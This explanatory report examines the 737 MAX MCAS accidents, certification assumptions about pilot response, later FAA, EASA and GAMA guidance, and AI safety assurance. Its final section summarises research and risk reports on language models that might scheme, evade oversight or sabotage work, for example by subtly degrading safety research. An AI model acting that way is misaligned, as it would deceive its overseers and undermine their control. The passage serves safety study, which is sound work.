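Some people at Boeing asked the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015, an employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single AOA sensor. In June 2016, an engineer asked what would happen if the AOA reading was faulty, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. The same month, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated MCAS activations, another engineer replied that he did not think this was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim.

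Boeing assumed that the pilot would fully retrim the aircraft after each activation, so it concluded that repeated activations were no worse than a single one. But if each activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 1.5, the stabiliser is 4 degrees out of position after four rounds, even though the pilot has responded every time.

Section 25.1302, the rule on design-related crew error, might have exposed some of this. But Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to the rule, so nobody designed human factors tests for it. The FAA was not well placed to notice, because it received only a summary of the hazard assessment, late in the project, and the assumptions about pilots were in Boeing's internal documents. The agency had initially kept approval of the relevant safety documents for itself, but then delegated it to Boeing.

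### Three crews and the same fault

The fault had occurred once before the first crash. On 28 October 2018, the Lion Air aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a left AOA sensor that a mechanic had just fitted. The three flights compare as follows:

| Flight | Left AOA reading above the right | First automatic nose-down movement | Crew's response | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | About 20° | 10 seconds | Countered several movements with the trim switches, then used the cutout switches | Landed at Jakarta |
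| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | 10 seconds | Countered more than 20 movements with the trim switches, the last few only partly | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | 9 seconds | Partly countered the first movement, later used the cutout switches | Crashed |

On all three flights, the stick shaker started at or just after take-off, vibrating the control column to warn of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's, and alerts came on for both. The Ethiopian crew also had a master caution alert. On each flight, MCAS began to push the nose down after the crew retracted the flaps.

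The House committee credits the safe landing on 28 October to a third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, realised what was happening and told the crew what to do. The captain moved the switches to cutout, moved them back, and returned them to cutout when the problem recurred. Afterwards he reported the alerts to maintenance but did not mention the cutout switches, so the next crew had no warning.

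The Lion Air 610 crew asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS from operating, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The crew responded by trimming the nose back up, but they only partly reversed the last few movements.

The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches after the second movement. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two short electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had switched the power back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

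None of the crews retrimmed within four seconds. Using the trim switches would have stopped the first movement, but on both Lion Air flights it ran for ten seconds. The Ethiopian captain began to trim about 12 seconds after the start of a nine-second movement. The pilots may well have pulled on the column sooner, as Boeing's first assumption required, but the assumption about immediate retrimming did not hold. The crew of 28 October was also slow and survived, so a slow first response did not by itself cause a crash.

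NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the pilots had not responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected. Others put more of the blame on the pilots. In February 2019, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, briefed two congressmen on the Lion Air accident, which the agency described as a "one-off". The captains in both accidents had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, although the Ethiopian Airlines first officer had only 207. Even if better crews would have coped, Boeing and the FAA were certifying the aircraft for the pilots who would fly it.

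### Why the simulator tests missed the problem

In Boeing's simulator sessions, the stabiliser moved by itself while everything else in the cockpit was normal. On the accident flights, the fault that set off MCAS also caused other warnings, which made the stabiliser problem harder to recognise.

A pilot who feels the stick shaker has reason to think the aircraft is close to stalling, and the usual response is to lower the nose. Pilots have separate checklists for disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. The crew of 28 October worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and only the last dealt with MCAS.

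Boeing had also assumed that pilots would identify a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for several seconds, stopped, and began again after the pilots had trimmed. Pilots of the 737 were used to the speed trim function moving the stabiliser automatically, and Indonesian investigators thought that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its movements for speed trim. Almost no airline pilot had heard of MCAS before the first crash.

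In fault-tree terms, Boeing treated two related events as independent. It tested how well pilots respond when the stabiliser moves, but the safety assessment depended on how well they respond when a false AOA reading causes that movement. Just as one power failure can stop two pumps that share a supply, a single false reading can both move the stabiliser and make pilots less able to respond.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts. It recommended that Boeing reassess the 737 MAX with all the possible alerts included, that other manufacturers do the same for their aircraft, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that there was no method for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design, and it also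 criticized the qualitative methods. The NTSB believed that better methods probably existed by 2019, but manufacturers did not yet have to use them.

### The FAA estimates a crew failure rate

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the 737 MAX flight manual. The instructions listed the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. They did not mention MCAS. The FAA had removed the name from a draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse crews in an emergency.

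FAA engineers then used the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to calculate the risk of relying on the new instructions without changing the software. In their analysis, dated 3 December 2018, they assumed that one pilot in a hundred would fail to react properly to uncommanded MCAS. They predicted more than 15 fatal accidents, or roughly one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths in a fleet that the FAA expected to number 4,800 aircraft and fly for about 30 years.

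So after an accident the FAA assigned a probability to crew error, although it had told manufacturers since 1988 that doing so was not feasible in a safety assessment. The two assessments have different purposes. During certification, the manufacturer can still change the design, and the FAA can insist on clear warnings and manageable tasks without estimating how often crews will fail. Once aircraft are in service, the agency has to decide how quickly airlines must fix a fault and whether the aircraft can fly in the meantime. Its procedure compares a calculated risk with a guideline, so it needs some estimate of how often crews will fail. A rough estimate may be enough to decide whether airlines have days or months to make the fix.

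The FAA expected Boeing to have new software by July 2019 and let the 737 MAX keep flying. By the time of the second crash, Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more, bringing the fleet to 387.

A rough calculation shows why the estimate may not have seemed alarming in the short term. Fifteen accidents among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is about one for every 10,000 years of aircraft service. For a fleet of 387 over the seven months to July, the expected number of crashes is

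15 ÷ (4,800 × 30) × 387 × 7/12 ≈ 0.02

or about a one-in-fifty chance of another accident before the fix. But the result is proportional to the crew's failure rate. If half of all crews would fail, the expected number is 1.2, and a second crash before July becomes more likely than not. The second crash came in March.

The House committee thought a failure rate of one crew in a hundred was far too optimistic, given what had happened to Boeing's own test pilot, and its report cites no evidence for that rate. By December 2018, two encounters with the fault were known, and one had ended in a crash. If only one crew in a hundred fails, the chance of at least one crash in two encounters is about 2 per cent. Two flights by the same aircraft are a very small sample, and the FAA was doing the calculation only because one of them had crashed. Later crews would also have the new instructions, but nothing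 in the record of those two flights supported a rate as low as one in a hundred.

There was also reason to doubt how much new instructions help. After a Helios Airways 737 lost cabin pressure and crashed in 2005, the FAA required crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude warning horn sounded. The JATR describes a later flight on which the crew did not put on their masks when the horn sounded, even though an FAA inspector was in the cockpit. Similar reports continued, and the FAA eventually required crews to discuss the procedure before flying.

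The estimate did little to protect passengers. It supported the case for redesigning MCAS, but Bahrami told the committee that work on new software had begun right after the first accident. He also said he was not familiar with the details of the analysis, and the committee never learned which other senior officials had seen it. The JATR recommended that after a fatal accident the FAA consider cutting the risk it tolerates while a problem is being fixed to between 10 and 25 per cent of the normal level. That would make the agency act sooner on a given estimate, but would not correct one that was much too low.

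### Would a number have exposed the risk before certification?

There is a good argument that it would have. A major failure condition may occur once in 100,000 flight hours. If this one becomes a catastrophe whenever the crew fails, then meeting the catastrophic limit requires a crew failure rate of no more than

10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴

or one in 10,000. The rate that the FAA assumed after the first crash was a hundred times higher, and would have put the design a hundred times over the limit.

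The FAA's post-accident figures lead to a similar conclusion. If one crew in a hundred fails to handle the fault and this produces 15 crashes, the fault must occur about 1,500 times over the life of the fleet. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies 60,000 hours, the fault occurs about five times in a million flight hours, which is acceptable for a major failure condition. The crash rate, however, is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, roughly fifty times the guideline for a catastrophic condition. On these figures, the sensor was reliable enough for the class Boeing had chosen, but Boeing had chosen the wrong class, and even an optimistic estimate of crew error would have revealed the mistake.

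The opposing argument is that Boeing would have produced a more optimistic estimate. The most favourable row of the earlier worked example, with two pilots who err independently, gives exactly one in 10,000. Boeing's use of the one-in-a-thousand figure for unusual flight conditions shows how a questionable factor can help a calculation reach its target. Simulator data would not necessarily have corrected the estimate, because Boeing was simulating a stabiliser that moved by itself. An analyst using THERP, the nuclear method, would have had the same problem if the task description left out the stick shaker and the disagreeing instruments. Even the FAA, which was not selling the aircraft and had just seen a crew fail, chose an estimate of one in a hundred.

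Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern different mistakes. If Boeing had been required to give a number, it would have had to state how much it was relying on pilots, and a reviewer who read that crews fail no more than once in 10,000 times would have had reason to ask for evidence. The number would not have shown that the tests left out the alerts. The reviewer would also have needed to be independent and to know about the ten-second result, but the FAA had delegated much of the review and apparently had not seen that result.

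Asking what happens if the crew does not respond in time would also have worked as a check, and it requires no error rate. The JATR recommended that the FAA examine every major hazard for which the crew's action is the main protection, to see whether it is potentially catastrophic and needs further protection in the design. Regulators could not ban all such reliance on pilots, because many failures require essential action from the crew. But people at Boeing already knew what would happen if a crew responded too late to MCAS, and the remedy was to compare readings from two sensors the aircraft already carried.

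## 2020 to 2026: how assumptions about crew response are now checked

Partly because of pressure from Congress, the FAA's guidance now tells manufacturers to consider what happens if a crew responds late or not at all. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which followed the two 737 MAX crashes, directed the FAA to make manufacturers account for realistic pilot response times when they assess significant changes to an existing airliner. It also barred the FAA from delegating compliance findings on critical design features until the agency had reviewed and validated the human factors assumptions behind them, which on the MAX had stayed in Boeing's internal documents.

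In its August 2024 circular on section 25.1309, the FAA emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times to them, citing section 115 of the Act as the reason. In the paragraphs on crew action, the FAA tells manufacturers to consider response time but gives no figure. Manufacturers must now explain the response time they assume, but the FAA has not replaced Boeing's four seconds with a measured value.

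### What the FAA now asks of manufacturers

Some designs comply with section 25.1309 only if a person notices a problem and acts on it. For these, the FAA asks the manufacturer to verify the following:

- The system actually provides the indication, and its sensors and logic detect the situation whatever the cause, phase of flight or operating conditions.
- People will in fact recognise the indication.
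- There is a reasonable expectation that they will complete the required action successfully and in time.

The manufacturer does this by consulting engineers, pilots and human factors specialists, and by reviewing service experience. In complex situations it may need to confirm the specialists' conclusions in a simulator or in flight. If the crew may not respond in the time available, the manufacturer has to work out which tasks or systems to change.

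Much of this resembles the 1988 conditions for crew credit. The main difference is that the FAA now describes the conditions as things to verify, whereas Boeing had largely assumed they were met.

The FAA still does not ask for a probability of crew error. It says quantitative assessments of such error are "not currently considered feasible", having added "currently" to its 1988 wording. If pilots can recognise the indications and the workload is not excessive, the analyst may treat the action as satisfactorily accomplished. Crew credit therefore still removes the whole chance of error from the analysis. Yet in the same chapter, the FAA tells manufacturers to consider the errors crews can reasonably be expected to make after a failure. It does not explain how an analyst should combine the two.

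EASA's AMC 25.1309 takes the same position on quantifying crew error. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), a method from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), cites both the American and European paragraphs and tells manufacturers to assume that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of crew errors.

#### When the crew does not act

The most useful addition is about rating the severity of failure conditions. A manufacturer may still rate a condition as less severe because of how the crew would respond, but the FAA says that the manufacturer should not use crew action "in lieu of appropriate system design". The manufacturer should also consider both the case where the crew acts and the case where the crew does nothing or acts late.

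For MCAS, this comparison would have been between a major failure condition and a catastrophic one, but it would not automatically have changed the class. When inaction has a severe result, the FAA says the failure may count as an "unsafe system operating condition", which requires warnings and an evaluation of the crew's response. A manufacturer that persuaded officials that pilots would respond could still class the condition as major, and a single sensor failure is allowed to cause a major condition. An official who wanted Boeing to compare the two angle-of-attack sensors could now cite the sentence about system design, but would have to decide what "appropriate" meant.

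The FAA also asks manufacturers to consider conditions that could make a failure harder to handle, such as smoke, acceleration and loss of communication. It does not list bursts of other alerts, which confused the MAX crews, but its wording is broad enough to cover them.

#### The warning has a failure rate, and the pilot does not

The FAA does want numbers for the equipment that warns the crew. If a failure would be catastrophic when nothing announces it, then the failure and the loss of its warning must together be extremely improbable. Suppose that a system fails once in 100,000 flight hours and that its warning light has a one-in-10,000 chance of being dead at the time:

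10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹

The design just meets the guideline. But if the pilots misread a working light one time in 10,000, the same catastrophe follows at the same rate, and the calculation doesn't include it. Making the light ten times more reliable would improve the calculated result tenfold, but the actual risk would fall by less than half, because the pilots would still misread the light as often as before.

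The FAA has general advice that could deal with this. When a manufacturer cannot validate an assumption that makes a failure condition acceptable, it should add conservatism or show that the uncertainty does not change its conclusion. An analyst could apply that test to pilots without claiming to know their error rate. In the earlier MCAS calculation, for example, a crew failure rate of one in 10,000 just met the catastrophic limit, while a rate of one in 100 gave a result 100 times the limit. The conclusion depends on the assumed crew failure rate, so the manufacturer would have to find more evidence or add protection to the design. The FAA does not mention crew credit in this advice, and it has given manufacturers little reason to try such an analysis because it has called crew error probabilities infeasible.

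### EASA's proposal for hazard assessments

EASA has gone further in describing how a manufacturer should check its assumptions. It has proposed a certification memorandum on crew behaviour in functional hazard assessments, the step at which Boeing classed uncommanded MCAS activation as major. EASA's reason, quoted by FlightGlobal, is that most applicants "do not conduct any systematic and structured activity" to show that their assumptions about crew behaviour are valid. This is serious because severity classes often depend on those assumptions. EASA also acknowledged that recent experience had shown a possible disparity between assumed and observed behaviour, a concern that the International Federation of Airworthiness links to the MAX accidents.

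Under the proposal, a manufacturer would have to follow a documented process and keep traceable evidence, focusing mainly on failure conditions whose classification depends on what the crew does. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness' *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments*, the memorandum covers how pilots recognise and diagnose a failure. It also sets criteria for how closely to examine an assumption and gives acceptable methods for doing so.

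The attention to diagnosis matters because the accident crews had to work out which of several simultaneous warnings pointed to the real problem. Boeing's simulator pilots only had to feel the stabiliser move and counter it, which tests recognition and response. If a manufacturer had written down how a pilot would get from the warnings to the right checklist, it would have had a reason to ask what else the pilot would be seeing.

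The memorandum would be guidance, since EASA's certification memoranda do not create legal obligations. A manufacturer could propose another way of supporting its assumptions, though it would find it harder to argue that they needed no support.

### Testing with unprepared crews

EASA's Amendment 28, adopted in December 2023, revised the guidance on section 25.1302. *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2022-07* (2023) records 98 comments on that part of the amendment, more than on any other part. Some commenters objected to systematic video recording of simulator trials. EASA removed the word "systematically", conceding that guidance cannot make recording mandatory, but a manufacturer that doesn't use video must be able to show that its observers missed nothing. This seems a reasonable compromise, since an observer taking notes can easily miss a hesitation of a few seconds.

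The rule apparently no longer includes the phrase "to the extent practicable". This may change less than it seems to, because EASA still discusses economic and operational practicability in a passage of the revised guidance that GAMA cites.

Regulators had meanwhile been applying nearly identical rules differently. The aviation authorities of Brazil, Canada, the European Union and the United States meet in a group called Certification Authorities for Large Transport Aircraft (CATA), and its paper *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew* describes the disagreement. EASA gave manufacturers credit for trials on unfinished equipment and followed the design through repeated rounds. The FAA preferred to keep the right to evaluate the final version. In extreme cases, a manufacturer's compliance could depend on one exercise at the end, when a redesign would be most difficult.

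The four authorities agreed that a strategy based on a single final test is generally unacceptable, and that measuring workload is not enough because a crew can be mistaken even when it is comfortable. Pilots in the tests must not know in advance which failures they will face. Pilots employed by the manufacturer may take part, but they must behave like ordinary airline pilots, not like experts helping to develop the aircraft. The sample of pilots should cover a wide range of training and experience.

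These terms would have improved Boeing's MCAS sessions, but the authorities still accept as few as three to five crews, though they recommend using as many as practicable. Samples this small can miss slow responses as easily as rare errors. If one crew in twenty takes more than ten seconds to respond to a failure, about three in four trials with five crews would include no crew that slow. Such trials can show that a typical pilot is slower than the manufacturer assumed, but they reveal little about the slowest pilots, who are the most likely to crash.

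The choice of pilots for such trials therefore matters a good deal. In December 2025, GAMA's Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group published a step-by-step guide to selecting representative ones.

### An industry method for predicting crew errors

Another response to small samples is to analyze possible errors on paper. GAMA's working group, which includes Boeing, Bombardier, Embraer and Garmin, reviewed reports on the MAX in 2023. It found no industry guidance on how to assess crew error, although the European rule was by then sixteen years old. In December 2024 it published a voluntary method to fill that gap. GAMA argues that analysis can cover more errors than a trial, because many errors are too rare to appear in one and trying to provoke a particular error may alert the pilot to it.

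#### One wrong heading, step by step

One of GAMA's scenarios begins just after take-off, when a pilot incorrectly enters a new heading on the panel that guides the autopilot. GAMA leaves its sample worksheet blank, so the classifications below are an illustration of the method.

The manufacturer first assembles a team with knowledge of human factors, flying, system design and system safety. The team assumes a trained, healthy and rested crew in an aircraft with no existing faults. It then breaks the job into tasks. For the heading change, these might be hearing the instruction, finding the knob, turning it and checking the number on the display.

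Next, the team takes a published list of error types and applies each one to each task. The Human Error Template, which GAMA uses as an example, has eleven types, including forgetting the task, doing it too early, doing it in the wrong direction, and misreading the information. Another type is "too much", which for the knob means turning it past the intended heading.

The team keeps only errors that are "reasonably expected in service", the phrase in section 25.1302. GAMA's examples include turning a knob too far and operating a similar control next to the intended one. Pressing a button instead of the intended knob may not qualify, even if both are on the same panel.

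The team then asks what would happen if nothing prevented or corrected the error. It rates the severity in each phase of flight, using the same classes as for equipment failures, and keeps the worst rating. An aircraft that holds a wrong heading near a busy airport could hit a hill or another aircraft, so the team rates that error as catastrophic.

After that, the team considers the protections, which GAMA calls mitigations:

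| What the mitigation does | Example | Effect on the analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops the error from affecting the aircraft | Logic that prevents the landing gear from retracting on the ground | Lowers severity |
| Makes the error less likely | A guard over a switch | Counts only as a last resort |
| Helps the crew notice and correct the error | An alert, or the other pilot noticing | Lowers severity |
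| Helps the crew manage effects they cannot fully undo | Flying on with the equipment that still works | Lowers severity |

In the heading example, the other pilot may notice the wrong number. If neither pilot does, the collision-avoidance system or the terrain warning should alert them in time to turn or climb. The remaining effect is a sudden increase in workload, which is major at worst. GAMA recommends accepting an error in normal conditions if its severity with mitigations is major or less, so this error is acceptable.

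#### Severity decides, and likelihood comes last

GAMA ranks errors by severity and does not calculate probabilities. If an error remains hazardous or catastrophic after the team has considered every practicable mitigation, the manufacturer may argue qualitatively that the error is too unlikely to expect in service. Time pressure, interruptions, rarely practised tasks and procedures performed from memory make an error more likely. Simple controls, frequent training and a design that requires two unusual actions in a row make it less likely.

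Analysts using THERP, the nuclear method, turn many of the same influences into multipliers, while GAMA's team uses them to reach a yes-or-no judgment. This avoids false precision but can hide disagreement. If one specialist thinks an error will occur once in a thousand flights and another thinks once in a million, both may still write that it is not reasonably expected. The difference matters because airlines fly millions of flights a year.

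The best part of the method is the comparison of an error's severity with and without mitigations. GAMA advises paying more attention when mitigations reduce the severity from catastrophic to major, because the design then depends heavily on them. A similar entry for MCAS would have recorded the design's dependence on pilots in a document that reviewers could question. However, GAMA says the analysis without mitigations may be unnecessary where the manufacturer has already established that an existing cockpit's protections work. A manufacturer could be tempted to take that shortcut with a derivative aircraft such as the MAX, though GAMA recommends a new or updated analysis where a change affects how the crew interacts with the cockpit.

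The method also relies on the crew to correct its own errors, since alerts, undo functions and a watchful second pilot help only if somebody notices and responds. GAMA asks the team to justify this reliance, and suggests that where several mitigations exist, the manufacturer can reason that at least one will be available. That reasoning is often sensible for equipment, but when applied to people it resembles the independence assumption that causes trouble in THERP, because a tired or overloaded crew may miss both the number on the display and the alert. GAMA also recommends assessing one error at a time, so the analysis may never include a second mistake made while correcting the first.

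A larger gap is that GAMA recommends no acceptable severity for errors that pilots make while responding to a failure. It reasons that the failure already has its own severity, so a hazardous failure, for example, cannot become less than hazardous when the crew also makes a mistake. That is true, but a team could still test whether the error makes the failure condition worse than the manufacturer classified it. On the MAX, a slow response turned a major condition into a catastrophic one, and GAMA's method sets no threshold for that case. GAMA instead refers manufacturers to the general duty to give crews timely information and to minimise errors that could create additional hazards.

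### Checking the assumptions against real flights

Some wrong assumptions will survive certification, however careful the manufacturer is. On 30 August 2024, EASA issued a memorandum on what manufacturers should do about them (*Certification Memoranda Overview*, 2024). *Final Certification Memorandum CM-21.A-A-003* gives guidance on analysing reports of events in which something the crew did, or failed to do, led or could lead to an unsafe condition.

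EASA's consultation draft, *Analysis of occurrence reports and determination of possible unsafe conditions* (2023), set out three steps. First, the manufacturer compares what the crew did with what it had assumed at certification. If the two differ, it then looks for the cause in the design, the procedures, the training or some combination. Finally, it decides whether the difference could make the aircraft unsafe. If so, it must tell EASA, which can order a correction.

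On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew retrimmed later than Boeing had assumed but landed safely. Under EASA's approach, that difference alone would call for an investigation. But the process depends on complete reports reaching the manufacturer quickly. The captain's report was incomplete, and the next crew crashed a day later. EASA has separately reminded airlines that they must send such reports to manufacturers as well as to authorities.

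The manufacturer also needs a record of how quickly it assumed pilots would respond, or it has nothing to compare with the report. EASA's proposal for documented hazard assessments would therefore make this later check more useful.

EASA's draft also covered events in airline simulators, which could be valuable because crews practise serious failures there far more often than they meet them in flight. If a thousand crews practised a response in a year and one in a hundred got it wrong, there would be about ten cases to study, whereas a certification trial with five crews would most likely have none. However, crews in training expect trouble, and EASA asked manufacturers to record the simulator's limitations and anything else that might bias the result.

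The FAA does quantify crew error once an aircraft is in service, using TARAM, the method it used for its 2018 estimate for MCAS. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed TARAM at the request of Congress. Their report, *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), advised the FAA to make better use of human reliability analysis. This would not require changing crew credit, since TARAM applies after certification.

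Event reports could supply some of the data for such analysis, but they mostly describe crews who had difficulty. To calculate an error rate from them, the FAA would also need to know how many crews handled the same fault and never filed a report.

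## 2024 to 2026: how regulators and developers assess AI behaviour

Aviation regulators treat AI as equipment, even where it takes over part of a pilot's job. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, issued in July 2024, lists "Avoid Personification" among its seven guiding principles. The FAA writes that an AI system "cannot be a copilot". It can do the work of an autopilot and change what pilots have to do, but it cannot take part in crew resource management or be accountable.

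The FAA has two reasons for not describing AI systems as people. When software takes over a task from a pilot, responsibility for the task passes to the designer, and calling the software a colleague obscures this. Pilots also need to know how their equipment malfunctions, and a pilot who thinks of an AI system as a person may expect it to fail in the ways people do.

The safety assessment depends on whether a pilot or an AI system makes a decision, such as which of three checklists to use after a failure. If a pilot chooses and the conditions for crew credit hold, the analyst leaves out the chance of a wrong choice. If an AI system chooses, a wrong choice is an equipment malfunction, which the manufacturer has to account for.

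The FAA expects its existing rules on systems and human factors to cover most uses of AI. Engineers would rely on development assurance, as they do for other software, and the FAA's roadmap contains no error rate for AI. But development assurance depends on tracing each part of a program to a requirement, and engineers cannot do that for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights set during training. They also struggle to list the ways a network can fail, because its odd behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable".

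The FAA therefore wants manufacturers to begin with uses where a failure would do little harm. In 2024 it thought internationally agreed methods might be possible in three to five years for critical uses of systems that stop learning before they enter service. It regarded systems that keep learning in flight as a subject for research.

The FAA considers "innocuity" the largest challenge. The term means roughly that whatever a system does beyond its intended function is harmless. The agency planned research into the types of aberrant behaviour that learned systems show, so that designers could allow for them. This is the closest the roadmap comes to discussing disposition, and the FAA treats it as an engineering problem.

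### EASA asks for failure probabilities

EASA is less strict about language. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes, for example, a "virtual co-pilot" that shares tasks with a human pilot, talks in ordinary language and can renegotiate who does what. But EASA still assesses such a system as equipment, with a functional hazard assessment, a list of failure modes and an assurance level.

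EASA does not quantify the reliability of conventional software, but if the safety assessment for machine learning has to be quantitative, it wants the developer's performance measurements to give a conservative estimate of how often each failure mode will occur.

An invented example shows what this involves. A camera system finds the runway during an approach, and its developer defines one failure mode as placing the runway more than 20 metres from its true position. In 10,000 test images the system does this twice. Allowing for chance, the true rate on similar images could be as high as about 6 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. The camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, so the developer has to plan for up to

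0.0006 × 36,000 ≈ 22 bad images per hour

Conventional software could then discard any position that disagrees with the previous few, and EASA tells developers to calculate how much such processing lowers the failure probability. That calculation is only safe if bad images occur one at a time. Low sun on a wet runway might spoil every image for a minute, leaving the filter with no good positions for comparison. EASA similarly warns developers of duplicated systems to check that the systems' errors are uncorrelated.

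The estimate is an average over all the inputs the system is likely to meet, so it can hide poor performance in a small group of conditions. EASA asks developers to look for such groups. The estimate also holds only within the operating conditions that the developer has declared, and the aircraft needs some way to detect when it has left them. EASA concedes in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more investigation.

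EASA asks developers to quantify how much worse a network could perform on new data than on its training data. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that EASA also acknowledges the available bounds are typically too loose for large networks. The paper's solution is to divide each input's range into a finite number of steps and check the network on every combination of inputs. Four inputs with 100 steps each make 100 million combinations, which a computer can work through. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words could receive about 10⁴⁷ different ten-word instructions, which is far too many to check.

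EASA will also not initially accept machine-learned components at the two highest assurance levels, which correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions. It cites limited experience and the lack of accepted methods for some of the harder objectives. The restriction also happens to leave only failure-rate limits that are practical to test. To support the limit for a major condition, 10⁻⁵ per hour, a tester needs about 300,000 representative hours without a failure, which a thousand copies running at once would complete in under two weeks.

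### The proposed European rules and the industry standard

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for AI regulations. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA drew up in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A planned second proposal would apply the general requirements to particular fields such as aircraft design.

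The proposal sorts AI systems by how much authority they have and how severe a failure would be. EASA's levels run from tools that only process information, through assistants and systems that act under human oversight, to "advanced automation" with little or no human intervention. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA would also require developers to define measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations in service, and would not allow a certified system to learn while operating. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and cautioned against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited authority in safety-critical work.

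Human factors evidence is a large part of the European approach. EASA wants authorities to ask whether the role that a developer expects people to play is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and it has written that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". That would have been a good question to ask about Boeing's assumptions about MCAS. EASA's concept paper also rules out systems that could create overreliance, which it defines as reliance that leaves the user unable to oversee the system. This will be hard to judge, because users of a system that is nearly always right get little practice in catching its errors.

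In June 2026, EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. In those operations, nobody is there to notice and correct an error, so the safety assessment depends more on how the AI system behaves.

Manufacturers will probably show compliance mainly through ED-324, also called ARP6983, a standard that the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes it as a two-stage design assurance process in which developers first design and validate the learned model, then implement it and verify it on the flight hardware. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* later listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, alongside a separate draft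 report on human factors.

| | Error rates | Development assurance | Human factors evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAA roadmap, 2024 | Sets none | Yes, scaled to severity | Under existing rules |
| EASA concept paper, 2024 | Estimates of failure probability where the assessment is quantitative | Yes, with added controls on data and training | Yes |
| EASA proposal, 2025 | Measurable performance indicators | Yes, scaled to authority and severity | Yes |
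| ED-324 / ARP6983, draft | Concentrates on the development process | Yes, its main subject | In a separate report |

### Safety arguments for general-purpose models

The aviation documents assume that a developer can state what a system is for and where it will operate. Developers of general-purpose language models cannot state either very precisely, because people use the models for almost any task. The failures also differ, since a runway detector may misread an image, whereas a model that writes software might plant a hidden flaw in the code.

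Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, gave an early classification of the arguments a developer could make. The developer first defines the setting and the outcomes it must prevent, then breaks the whole arrangement of models, people and safeguards into parts and looks at how each could contribute to a catastrophe. It can then argue in four ways:

| Argument | What it claims | Does it rest on disposition? |
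| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | No |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the system if it tried | Largely not |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause a catastrophe but will not | Yes |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | Yes, that of the advisers |

Phuong, Zimmermann, Wang and colleagues (2025) made an inability argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They gave models five tests of evading oversight and eleven of understanding and exploiting their own situation, reasoning that a model that fails them could hardly do serious harm by scheming. None of the models showed a worrying level of ability. This kind of argument doesn't depend on what a model would do if it were more capable, but it becomes harder to make as models improve and no longer holds once a model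 passes the tests.

Control arguments have a counterpart in EASA's policy on AI tools. If people fully and independently verify everything a tool produces, so that the safety of the result depends on their checking, EASA might not require the developer to qualify the tool.

#### Risk reports state their conclusions in words

Developers have begun to publish such arguments about their own models. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means misaligned actions, taken without instruction, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible", and in February 2026 it used almost the same words about a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not state the risk as a probability in either conclusion.

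The 2025 report combines claims about the model's disposition and its inability to do certain things with an analysis of specific risks. Anthropic was moderately confident both that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Anthropic did not consider these two claims sufficient, so it also examined the most plausible routes to harm one at a time, such as subtly poor work on safety research, and considered what would limit each. The evidence included tests of the model's behaviour and capabilities and a description of the company's safeguards. METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument.

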